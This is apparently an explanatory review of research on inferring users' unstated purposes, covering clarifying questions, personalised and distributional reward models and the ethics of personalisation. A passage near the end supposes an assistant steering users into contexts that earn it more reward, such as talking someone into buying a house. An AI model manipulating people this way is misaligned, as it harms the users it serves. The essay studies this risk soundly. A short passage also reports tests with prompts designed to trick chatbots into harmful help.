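In a larger trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults prepared for a doctor's appointment using either a simple chatbot or one that followed a structured process. Both used the same underlying model. Among those who answered a survey afterward, 74% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used the simple one. Of the structured chatbot's users, 81% felt confident about what to ask the doctor,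 compared with 67% of the simple chatbot's users.

Gathering context was only one of five steps in the structured process, which also included explaining what to expect and suggesting questions for the doctor, so the trial can't show how much the assistant's own questions contributed. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the conversations also preferred the structured version, but their ratings of individual conversations did not correlate significantly with the users' ratings. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that doctors and patients notice different things. This is another reason to be cautious about using outside annotators' ratings in place of ratings from the people who need the response.

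*CollabLLM* (2025) reports a trial in which 201 people each wrote a document, such as a blog post, with one of three assistants. People spent 10.4% less time with the assistant trained to take account of the later conversation than with the original model. A version only instructed to be proactive asked unnecessary questions and was slower than the trained one. In a separate question-answering test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions but also, unnecessarily, on 28% of clear ones.

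Ordinary preference data would probably have discouraged this behaviour. *Diverging Preferences* found that AI judges mark down clarifying questions, and *CollabLLM* gives an example of why. A user asked for a program to split a text file into words. An AI judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred finished code based on wrong assumptions over a reply that asked about the user's needs. When the researchers simulated the next few turns and scored the result, the reply that asked scored higher. A developer who wants an assistant to ask about purpose may need to judge whole conversations instead of first replies.

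### How questions affect the user's own judgment

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each response, and the other half answered none. The researchers had language models write paragraphs in advance, checked them, and assembled each response from them. This gave the researchers unusually close control over the responses.

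Each task involved three smaller decisions, each with two options that suited different people. For example, one person might want to install the lock herself and another might want someone to do it for her. The assistant asked the user about two of the decisions, followed the answers, and picked at random on the remaining one. The questions therefore raised the average number of decisions that matched the user's preference from 1.5 to 2.5 out of three.

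People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, averaging 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9 for the others. They also asked for changes based on personal preference less often, in 11% of cases compared with 19%. Even 19% is low for an assistant that picked at random, which suggests that many mismatches didn't bother people enough to mention. But the decisions were hypothetical, and people who had to use the lock might have objected more.

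The questions also made people less careful. Some responses were designed to break one of the user's stated requirements, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it installed within a week. People accepted 52% of these responses unchanged if they had answered questions, compared with 39% if they hadn't. They also spent less time reading if they had answered questions, 55 seconds instead of 81. Among those who had answered questions, people accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a decision the assistant had asked about and 43% when it concerned another decision.

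Zheng and colleagues suggest that people either felt those decisions were settled or saw their own preference in the response and didn't examine it further. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who collects choices after clarifying questions will record some approval that comes from feeling understood, even when the response doesn't meet the user's needs.

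### Answering first and correcting later

The assistant can also respond immediately and let the user correct it. Suppose each reply a user has to write lowers her score by *c* points. If the assistant asks everyone about the mortgage question before answering, the average score is 5.8 − *c*. If it gives everyone the short answer and then a longer one to buyers who request it, the average is 5.8 − 0.4*c*, because only the buyers have to reply. This works well if buyers do ask for more. If a tenth of them gave up after the short answer, the average would fall by about 0.4 points.

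*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares these options. It generates several things the user might mean, estimates how well a response would serve each, and asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, the system often estimated no advantage in asking first. Language models played the users in these tests, and real people may be less willing to write corrections.

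Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did not adapt in this way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models asked for clarification less often as they put more effort into reasoning. This could make matters worse when a prompt is ambiguous. More reasoning may improve the answer to the model's chosen interpretation, but it can't reveal whether the person asking about mortgages has a meeting in two minutes or is about to buy a house.

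## Training experiments that infer the purpose from past choices

A user's past choices may contain clues to a purpose that her prompt leaves out. Someone who has just picked the longer of two answers about interest rates probably doesn't need a quick answer before a meeting, so she may want a long answer about mortgages too. Researchers have trained several kinds of reward model to infer hidden context from choices. Most of these models associate the hidden context with a person, but a purpose may last for only one conversation.

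### Scoring a response with a range

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of scores, so that a response some people love and others hate looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre. In their simpler version, the model gives each response a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which describe a bell curve of possible scores. To predict a choice, imagine drawing one score from each response's curve and picking the response with the higher score. If a person chose A over B, the loss is

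$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where *Φ*(*t*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *t*. Training moves the means apart when people agree and widens the curves when they don't.

A categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that A draws the higher score, with ties counting as half. It can represent a distribution with two peaks, which suits the long mortgage answer better than a bell curve does. In the earlier table of utilities, that answer is worth either 10 points, to buyers, or 0, to people with a meeting.

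The ranges also provide a measure of how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset. Explained variance is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses, as opposed to the spread within each response:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

An *r*² of 1 means that hidden context makes no difference. If a model recovered the true utilities of the three mortgage answers, *r*² would be only about 0.08, because the average utilities are fairly close together (1.8, 3.6 and 4.0), while the long answer's utility varies by 10 points between purposes.

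### A test with a known hidden criterion

Researchers usually can't observe hidden context either, which makes these models hard to check. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one half and the less harmful one in the other. They trained models on each half and on both together, without giving the models the annotators' criterion.

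| Judgments used for training | *r*², mean and standard deviation | *r*², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both versions when the researchers mixed the two criteria, so the models' output did reflect the missing information. A criterion that a company gives its annotators is only a rough stand-in for a user's purpose, but few other tests come as close to having a known purpose that the data don't record.

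The individual values are much less useful than the comparison. The categorical version gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, and the simpler version gave 0.53 for the mixture. A developer who trained one model on one dataset and got 0.53 couldn't tell whether the annotators had used one criterion or two. Random choices and differences in taste also widen the ranges, so a low value isn't evidence of hidden purposes in particular.

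A developer can still use the ranges to be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of the data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. The categorical version did so for 32% when the researchers ranked responses by their average score, but for 13% when they ranked them by a score near the bottom of the range. The cautious ranking was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

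The same caution would favour the medium mortgage answer if it were applied to the answers' true utilities. The medium answer is worth at least 2 points to everyone, while the short and long answers are each worthless to somebody. Choosing it is a reasonable default when nobody knows the user's purpose. But a range doesn't record who gave which score, so it can't help a system give the short answer to one person and the long answer to another.

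### Detecting real disagreements

The loss for the simpler version depends only on the ratio of the gap in means to the combined standard deviation. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the short mortgage answer to the long one. A gap of 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 2 predicts this split, and so does a gap of 0.125 with a combined standard deviation of 0.5. The model therefore can't learn from the votes on that pair whether people feel strongly.

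*Diverging Preferences* adds information about the strength of each preference. It assumes that an annotator calls a tie if their scores for the two responses differ by less than 0.5, reports a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and reports a strong one if they differ by more. The model predicts how often each label should occur, and training brings these predictions closer to the labels annotators gave. In the mortgage example, 47% of annotators should report a strong preference for one response or the other if the spread is wide, but fewer than 1% should if it is narrow. The method also allows people's scores for two similar responses to rise and fall together, and estimates how much they do so from how often annotators called a tie.

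They tested whether the model could tell a strongly divided pair from another pair. In MultiPref it was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss and 45.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels. In HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings was right 64.8% of the time, compared with at most 48.9% for ordinary reward models. These percentages are AUROC scores, for which guessing gives 50%. The gains over ordinary reward models are about 16 percentage points in both datasets, which slightly overstates the improvement because the ordinary models did worse than guessing. Measured from chance, the gains are 11.5 and 14.8 points.

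The MultiPref model also predicted individual choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model, so detecting disagreement did not reduce accuracy. A detector that is right 60% to 65% of the time could help a developer find prompts worth studying, though it would miss many. It also would not show why people disagreed over the prompts it found.

### Encoding a person's past choices

A reward model needs some information about each person to serve people differently. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) get this information from a few of the person's earlier choices. Their method has four steps.

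1. A language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder network reads several choices by the same person and summarises them as a code *z*. More exactly, it outputs a bell curve over possible codes, which can stay wide if the choices aren't very informative.
3. The reward model receives a new response together with a code drawn from this curve, and gives the response a score.
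4. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together, so that the codes it infers from some of a person's choices help to predict her other choices.

If *C* is the set of earlier choices and the person went on to choose A over B, the loss is

$$-\mathrm{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log\sigma(r(A,z)-r(B,z))\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, except that the scores depend on the code. The other term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's curve *q* moves away from a standard curve *p* shared by everyone. It makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few choices.

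Comparisons determine only differences between scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that different codes could produce scores on very different scales. This caused problems when they trained one system on all the codes. They therefore replaced each score with the predicted probability that the response would beat other responses, given the same code. This puts everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards how much each person cares, as the Borda count does. The loss matters only when the system is unsure whom it is serving and has to weigh one possible mistake against another.

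### Giving each user weights over shared scores

Another approach starts from the idea that people differ mainly in how much they care about the same few qualities. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train one network to output several scores for each response, and give every user her own set of weights, which add up to 1. Her personal score for a response is the weighted sum

$$r_u(A)=w_u^{\top}R(A)$$

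where *R*(A) is the list of shared scores and *w*ᵤ the list of user *u*'s weights. Training finds the network and all the weights together by minimising

$$\sum_u \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{(A,B)}\log\!\Big(1+e^{-w_u^{\top}(R(A)-R(B))}\Big)$$

over the *n*ᵤ pairs in which each user chose A over B. When a new user arrives, the network stays fixed and training fits only her weights, so a few choices may be enough.

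*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) use the same kind of weighted sum. The second paper also proves a bound on the error. Collecting more choices from a fixed number of annotators can't remove all the error the bound allows for, because those annotators may not be typical, but collecting choices from more people can. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is smallest when each comes from a separately sampled annotator. But a single choice from each person would reveal little about anyone's weights, so a developer needs to balance the number of annotators against the number of choices from each.

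A mixture model makes a stronger assumption, that each user belongs to one of a few groups with their own reward functions *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. If *π*ₖ is the share of people in group *k*, the probability of all the choices one person makes is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\prod_{(A,B)}\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big)$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this, added up over people. The product contains every choice the person made, because the model assumes that she never changes groups. A developer who suspected that purposes changed between conversations could take the product over one conversation instead.

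Later work mostly refines the weighted sum. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users have in common from how they differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating a user's estimated weights as certain, even though the estimates may be based on very few choices.

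### Simulated users and real ones

Many of the impressive results come from simulated users. The table compares models that use no information about the person choosing with models that use some of that person's earlier choices.

| Test | Who made the choices | Earlier choices used | Accuracy ignoring the person | Accuracy using her choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness or honesty (Poddar and colleagues) | Two simulated users | 2–8 | 50% | 75% |
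| Four qualities (Poddar and colleagues) | Four simulated users | 2–8 | 53% | 61% |
| Mixtures of ten reward models (Bose and colleagues) | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86% | 93% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Bose and colleagues) | 20 real annotators | 50 | 60% | 66% |
| PRISM conversations (Bose and colleagues) | 643 real participants | About 4 | 61% | 71% |

Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each always chose the response rated higher for one quality, such as honesty. They also removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so with two users, a model that ignored who was choosing could hardly exceed 50% accuracy. Bose and colleagues built simulated users by taking weighted sums of ten reward models' scores, which is exactly the structure their method assumes. These tests show that the methods can find hidden types when the types exist and never change, but they provide no evidence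 about how often real people fit that description.

The gain for real people was smaller in the Reddit test, and it fell from about 6 points to 2 when both models were trained on more data. The gain in PRISM was larger, at 10 points, even though it relied on far fewer choices per person. This may be because PRISM's designers asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects, on which people have lasting differences. In the same test, Poddar and colleagues' method did worse on new participants than a model that ignored identity (58% against 61%), though a rival team ran the comparison.

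Neither dataset is well suited to finding purposes. The Reddit annotators all did the same task, comparing summaries, so differences between them are more likely to come from taste or from how they read the instructions. PRISM participants chose their own topics but held only about six conversations each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a newer method for adapting to a user from a few examples, relies on the same two datasets.

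### Inferring a written profile

Pitis and colleagues tried to express the hidden context in words. They created profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose, as each user would, between responses to the prompts in their reversal dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then read a sample of one user's choices and wrote a profile to explain them. The researchers gave this inferred profile to their context-aware reward model and checked how well the model predicted the user's other choices.

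| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 64% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 70% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76% |
| The true profile | 80% |

On average, two choices provided about 40% of the benefit of knowing the true profile, and 32 choices provided about 85%. Results varied widely between users. For one user, the model's accuracy rose from 31% without a profile to 76% after 32 choices. It started so low because the model's default assumptions ran against her preferences. For another user, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53% to 61%.

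This is encouraging evidence that a few choices can reveal something that affects many others, but the same language model made the choices and inferred the reasons for them, which probably made the task easier than it would be with people. The pairs also came from a dataset designed so that context would reverse the preference. Each imaginary user kept one profile across every prompt, so the experiment is much more like learning someone's taste than learning why she is asking about mortgages today.

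### When the purpose changes between conversations

Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that a user might want professional answers in technical discussions and sympathetic ones in casual conversation. They report that most studies still assume a user's preferences are constant, because letting them vary is complicated to implement.

With a weighted sum, this assumption means the model averages over each person's purposes instead of over the population. Suppose the shared scores in the mortgage example are usefulness for a quick answer and usefulness for learning. The short answer scores 3 and 0 on these, and the long answer scores 0 and 10. A woman who has a meeting half the time and is studying house purchases the other half will choose each answer equally often. To match her choices, training gives her a weight of about 0.77 on quick answers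 and 0.23 on learning. Both answers then get a personal score of about 2.3, so the model treats her as indifferent even though she had a clear preference every time.

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing models mix a person's stable traits with the circumstances of a particular episode, and it tries to separate the two. Its model converts each past choice into a vector that represents a likely reason for the choice, then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a shared list of "persona" types. A person can have several types, which the model combines with the current episode to predict her next choice. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss plus two other terms, one that keeps each vector close to its entry in the list and one that encourages the model to use the whole list. The paper reports notable gains when a person's new episodes differ from her past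 ones.

But an episode in this model consists of a question and the candidate responses. The person with the meeting and the house buyer send the same question and see the same responses, so their episodes are identical. The model could distinguish them only by their personas, and a persona inferred from past choices may reflect purposes they no longer have. In the paper's example, someone making decisions at work and someone shopping online both prefer concise replies. The paper attributes this to a shared "efficiency-driven persona", but both may just have been busy that day.

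*P-GenRM* (2026) is a little more flexible because it groups preferences inferred in different scenarios, so one user's preferences can fall into more than one group. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) comes closer still to inferring a purpose for each session. Its method, CODuel, uses completed sessions to learn the common kinds of preference and how often each occurs. For each new user, it starts from these frequencies and updates its estimate after every choice she makes. It may also show her a less promising pair of responses if her choice is likely to improve later responses.

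CODuel treats each session as a new person, but the calculation doesn't require this. Suppose 60% of sessions involve someone in a hurry and 40% someone who wants to learn, and people choose the answer that suits their purpose 80% of the time. If a user first chooses a short answer, the probability that they are in a hurry rises from 60% to 86%. If the first choice is a long answer instead, the probability falls to 27%. A developer could restart this calculation whenever the same person begins a new conversation, to avoid assuming that their purpose is unchanged.

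Most conversations probably contain no such choices, which is a practical problem for methods that rely on them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that several leading methods, including LoRe and Poddar and colleagues' encoder, need labelled comparisons from the user they are serving. Only one of the paper's families of test data could supply these, because in the others each user had a history but had never compared two responses.

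The user's earlier messages are a more plentiful source of information. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used 180 conversations, half from PRISM and half from a commercial collection. A model answered each user's last message with and without the earlier turns, and another model judged whether the difference between the answers could change what the user did, for example because they recommended different products. After the sample was weighted to match the full collections, the second model found such a difference in 44.7% of cases. When the first model received a summary of the earlier turns of at most 160 words, the rate was still 30.8%.

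Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the model wrote only one answer under each condition, and two answers to the same conversation can also recommend different things. The judge rated answers written from the summary almost as satisfying as those written with the full conversation (3.78 and 3.80 out of 4, against 3.31 with no earlier turns), which makes chance a more plausible explanation. The earlier turns also contained budgets, corrections and the subject under discussion, so purpose accounts for only part of the effect. On the other hand, the judge ignored differences that were only in the amount of detail. It would usually have counted a short and a long answer about mortgages as the same, although the difference matters a lot to someone with two minutes to read.

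Information from other conversations is less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the model was instructed to use stored facts about participants where appropriate, participants preferred answers that drew on those facts in 38.7% of comparisons and answers without them in 41.9%. When it was encouraged to use them whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers then trained a reward model on features of the answers, including whether they made unwarranted assumptions about the person. It correctly predicted clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge. Models trained on people's choices seem able to partly learn when to ignore what they know about a user.

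### How accurate a guess has to be

Barreto and colleagues show that knowing the user before choosing a response never lowers the expected reward. However, a wrong guess about the user can lower it.

In the earlier mortgage example, a system that acts on its guess has to be right more than 69% of the time to do better than giving everyone the long answer. If it guesses correctly with probability *q*, whichever purpose the user has, the average utility is

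$$0.6\times 3q+0.4\times 10q=5.8q$$

The long answer's average is 4.0, and 4.0/5.8 is about 0.69.

The accuracy figures from the experiments can't be compared directly with this threshold. LoRe predicted 71% of choices on PRISM correctly, but those choices include pairs that nearly everyone would judge the same way. A model can predict those without any information about the user's purpose.

For a single user, the short answer is better than the long one only if the system assigns a probability above about 77% to her having a meeting, because 3 × 0.77 is about equal to 10 × 0.23. This limits the value of even a perfect profile. If the profile correctly showed that she had a meeting 70% of the times she asked questions like this, the short answer would still be the worst of the three to give her, unless something in the current conversation suggested that she had one now.

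A system that is unsure of the user's purpose could give the long answer when it guesses that she is buying a house, and the medium answer, rather than the short one, when it guesses that she has a meeting. The medium answer is worth 2 points to someone with a meeting and 6 to a buyer, so the system loses far fewer points if it mistakes a buyer for someone with a meeting.

| Accuracy of the guess | Long answer for everyone | Short or long, by guess | Medium or long, by guess |
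|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

This more cautious policy is better than both giving everyone the long answer and switching between short and long answers only when the guess is right between 57% and 80% of the time. To use it well, a system needs a good estimate of how often its guesses are wrong, and a method that treats a user's weights as certain doesn't provide one.

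The system also has to allow for a buyer losing more from a wrong guess than someone with a meeting does. Two-way choices can't reveal this difference if people always pick the answer that suits them. If a developer assumed both mistakes were equally bad, the system would give the short answer whenever a meeting seemed more likely than not.

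## Arguments about which purposes a system should act on

Even a system that always identified a user's purpose correctly would need a rule for when to act on it, because users sometimes want things that would harm other people or that they will later regret.

### The case for personalisation

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop combining everyone's preferences into one score. Much of the paper is about lasting differences between people, but the argument also covers purpose. For example, the same person may want different answers when casually exploring a subject than when making a critical decision.

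One premise is that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result showing that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the outcome. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, but the general point seems right. However, personalisation doesn't avoid the problem. A system that assigns a 70% probability to a user having a meeting must still weigh that possibility against the chance that she is buying a house, so it combines the interests of possible users instead of actual ones.

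Another premise is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This depends on the system guessing each user's purpose correctly. In the mortgage example, choosing between the short and long answers with 80% accuracy produces a higher average score than giving everyone the long one. It raises the average for people with a meeting from 0 points to 2.4, but lowers the average for buyers from 10 to 8.

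Gârbacea also argues that averaging serves a hypothetical user who matches no real person. That can happen when averaging produces a compromise, but it doesn't happen in the paper's own example, where 60% of annotators prefer direct responses, 40% prefer caveats, and the averaged model learns to be direct. That model suits the majority well, so the complaint is about how it treats the other 40%.

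Gârbacea answers the objection that current models are good enough by arguing that satisfied users have nothing better to compare them with. This is a fair reason to distrust satisfaction figures, but it doesn't show that personalised answers would be better. The paper supports that claim with gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised models. Those gains come from adapting to a person, so they are weak evidence that adapting to a particular occasion would help.

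The case is strongest when the user has stated her purpose, because the system doesn't have to guess.

### False purposes

Users can lie about their purposes, though they often have nothing to gain. For example, someone who falsely claims to be buying a house just gets a longer answer about mortgages. Lying matters more when it gets the user help that could be used to hurt other people, such as when someone falsely claims to be a pharmacist and asks which medicines are lethal together.

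If answering an honest user does *b* units of good and answering a liar does *h* units of harm, answering does more good than harm only when the share of liars is below

$$\frac{b}{b+h}$$

If helping a liar does 50 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, a system should act on a stated purpose only when fewer than about 2% of the people who state it are lying. That share will rise as more people learn that the claim works. A sensible system would therefore accept stated purposes in questions about mortgages and give them much less weight in questions about lethal medicines. It probably wouldn't learn this from annotators who are told to treat every stated purpose as true.

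### Personal data and stereotypes

A system needs information about a user to infer an unstated purpose. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe privacy as a risk that underlies all the effects of personalisation. They also warn that a system with little data on someone may make assumptions based on where that person lives or on similar people. They cite researchers who used a language model to profile speakers' values and took the remark "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence. Gârbacea adds that a system can infer someone's health, finances or politics from seemingly harmless preferences, such as a preferred style of communication.

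One reply is that serving a user's purpose can take much less data than building a profile of her. She can say what she wants an answer for, and the system can discard that information when the conversation ends. Gârbacea also proposes letting users see, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them.

This reply works better for some purposes than others. "I've just been diagnosed" expresses a purpose for one conversation, but it is also extremely private information. A system also can't avoid making assumptions, although Kirk and colleagues are encouraged by a chatbot called Sparrow that had a rule against making them. For example, a system that gives everyone the short mortgage answer in effect assumes that everyone is in a hurry. It seems better to rely on what the user has written in the current conversation than on what kind of person she appears to be.

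### Standards that hold for every purpose

If every user gets a model that behaves differently, regulators may be unable to check any of these models. Gârbacea replies that only some behaviour should vary. Developers can freely adapt tone, length, format and technical level, but sensitive or emotionally charged subjects need safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and limits on harm to other people should be the same for everyone. Guan and colleagues propose a similar order of priority, in which personal preferences operate within limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness is an odd choice for a fixed limit, since what helps someone depends on what they are trying to do.

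A system that adapts to users' purposes may be easier to audit than one that adapts to the users themselves. An inspector could send the same request, with the same stated purpose, from two very different accounts and check that the answers match.

The boundary between style and accuracy is less clear than Gârbacea's categories suggest. The one-line mortgage answer is accurate, but a buyer who received it by mistake would learn nothing about fees or variable rates. Gârbacea's guiding principle is that behaviour may vary if it mainly affects the user. This doesn't explain why accuracy should be fixed, because a false answer about mortgages also mainly affects the user. A better reason to fix accuracy is that almost nobody asking a factual question wants to be misled. That reason would still allow a novelist to request a con man's false sales pitch.

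### What people want on reflection

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could reasonably conclude that she wants more, when she would like someone to take the bowl away. They argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they treat time spent as a measure of what people want, and that even a platform that cares only about its users' wellbeing can make it.

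Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. After each item in a feed, there is a probability *q* that the forward-looking self still wants more, and a probability *p* that impulse carries the user to the next item regardless. A wanted item is worth *v* on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of what she could have done instead. If she stays as long as she wants more, then on average

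$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit}=\frac{v}{1-q}-W\times\text{items viewed}$$

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so that she wants five items on average.

| Probability that impulse carries her on, *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 14 | −4 |

As the content gets more compelling, she stays longer and benefits less. In the last row, a user who foresaw the result would not visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

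Choosing between two chatbot answers is usually more deliberate than scrolling, but the same conflict can arise. A student working at midnight may choose a finished essay over feedback on her draft, even though she took the course to learn to write. She wants both to finish the essay and to learn, but her choice reflects only the wish to finish.

One objection to serving people's considered wishes is that the developer has to decide what they are. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the real ones. A system that assumed this about every request would lecture people who wanted a quick answer. They don't recommend going that far, and point out that a good host can keep refilling the salad without banning crisps. One fairly safe approach is to let users set rules in advance. If the student tells the assistant in September to give her only feedback,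 it can remind her of this at midnight without imposing anyone else's idea of what is good for her.

The system might also change the user's purpose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a system rewarded across many contexts has an incentive to move people into the contexts that earn it the most reward. In the mortgage example, the best answer earns 3 points from someone with a meeting and 10 from a buyer, so the system would gain 7 points by talking the person with the meeting into buying a house. This can't happen if training scores a single reply for a fixed purpose, but it can when developers score whole conversations, which is otherwise a good way to encourage clarifying questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between sequences of contexts, but they say it is unclear how to do this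 at scale.

### Bounds, roles and shared answers

Kirk and colleagues accept personalisation but divide control over it into three tiers. In the first, the model's provider must enforce legal restrictions, such as those on terrorist content. In the second, the provider or a company building a product on the model can add its own restrictions and requirements. In the third, users decide the rest. No tier can override the one above it, so a user can't get bomb-making advice by giving a good reason for wanting it.

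The framework mostly settles who decides which purposes a system should act on. Kirk and colleagues don't say what principles companies should use to set their own limits, but those limits would determine which purposes count in most difficult cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to train systems to meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than to match preferences. They argue that preference data already reflects such standards to some extent, because annotators judge whether a response is helpful or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wanted in one context carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It also considers the person's deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request,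 and it refuses to harm others.

An assistant in this role still has to learn what each user wants, so the role mainly guides how it uses that information. The role could also change what developers ask annotators. Two people who imagine different reasons for the mortgage question may disagree about which answer is better, but agree about what a good assistant should do when it doesn't know the reason. The weakness is that people also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should settle this collectively, but that would be hard to arrange.

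Sometimes the assistant can avoid choosing between purposes. It could put the one-line mortgage answer first and the details underneath, so that someone with a meeting can stop reading. If the extra text made the answer worth half a point less to that person and no less to buyers, the average would be 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5, close to the 5.8 possible if the assistant knew everyone's purpose. This doesn't work for the student, because a finished essay placed below the feedback would still tempt her. Gârbacea suggests that a system unsure how much detail someone wants should ask.

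### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses unstated purposes. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

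The revision also removed most of the detailed rules about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This makes it more important for a model to infer why someone asked, which it doesn't need to know to follow a fixed rule about length.

OpenAI doesn't want its models to obey only the instructions the company considers good for society. It explained earlier, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The Spec still sets firm safety limits, so the result is fairly close to personalisation within bounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request that fits several purposes is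 often a difficult case.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, is closer in form to the role-based approach. It sets out the values and character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic aims to make all its other training consistent with it. If annotators favour a response that conflicts with the constitution, the constitution should therefore take priority. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so neither document is evidence that a model infers purposes well.

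### A request for blunt medical odds

Suppose someone writes, "What are the odds of surviving five years with this cancer? Be blunt." She may be a patient, a patient's daughter or a medical student.

Under Gârbacea's categories, the survival figure has to be the same for all three. Developers may freely adapt tone, including bluntness, but an emotionally charged subject needs safeguards, and the categories don't settle which consideration takes priority. Under Kirk and colleagues' tiers, what the assistant should do depends on who runs the service. A cancer charity could require its chatbot to add a nurse's phone number to every survival figure, while a general assistant might leave the matter to the user. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe would probably give the figure, since doing so respects the user's right to make an informed decision and doesn't require pretending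 to know who she is.

The argument about considered wishes is less decisive here than it seems. A patient who asks for the figure once, before deciding on treatment, probably wants it on reflection too. If she asks again every night at 3 a.m., her case is more like the crisps example.

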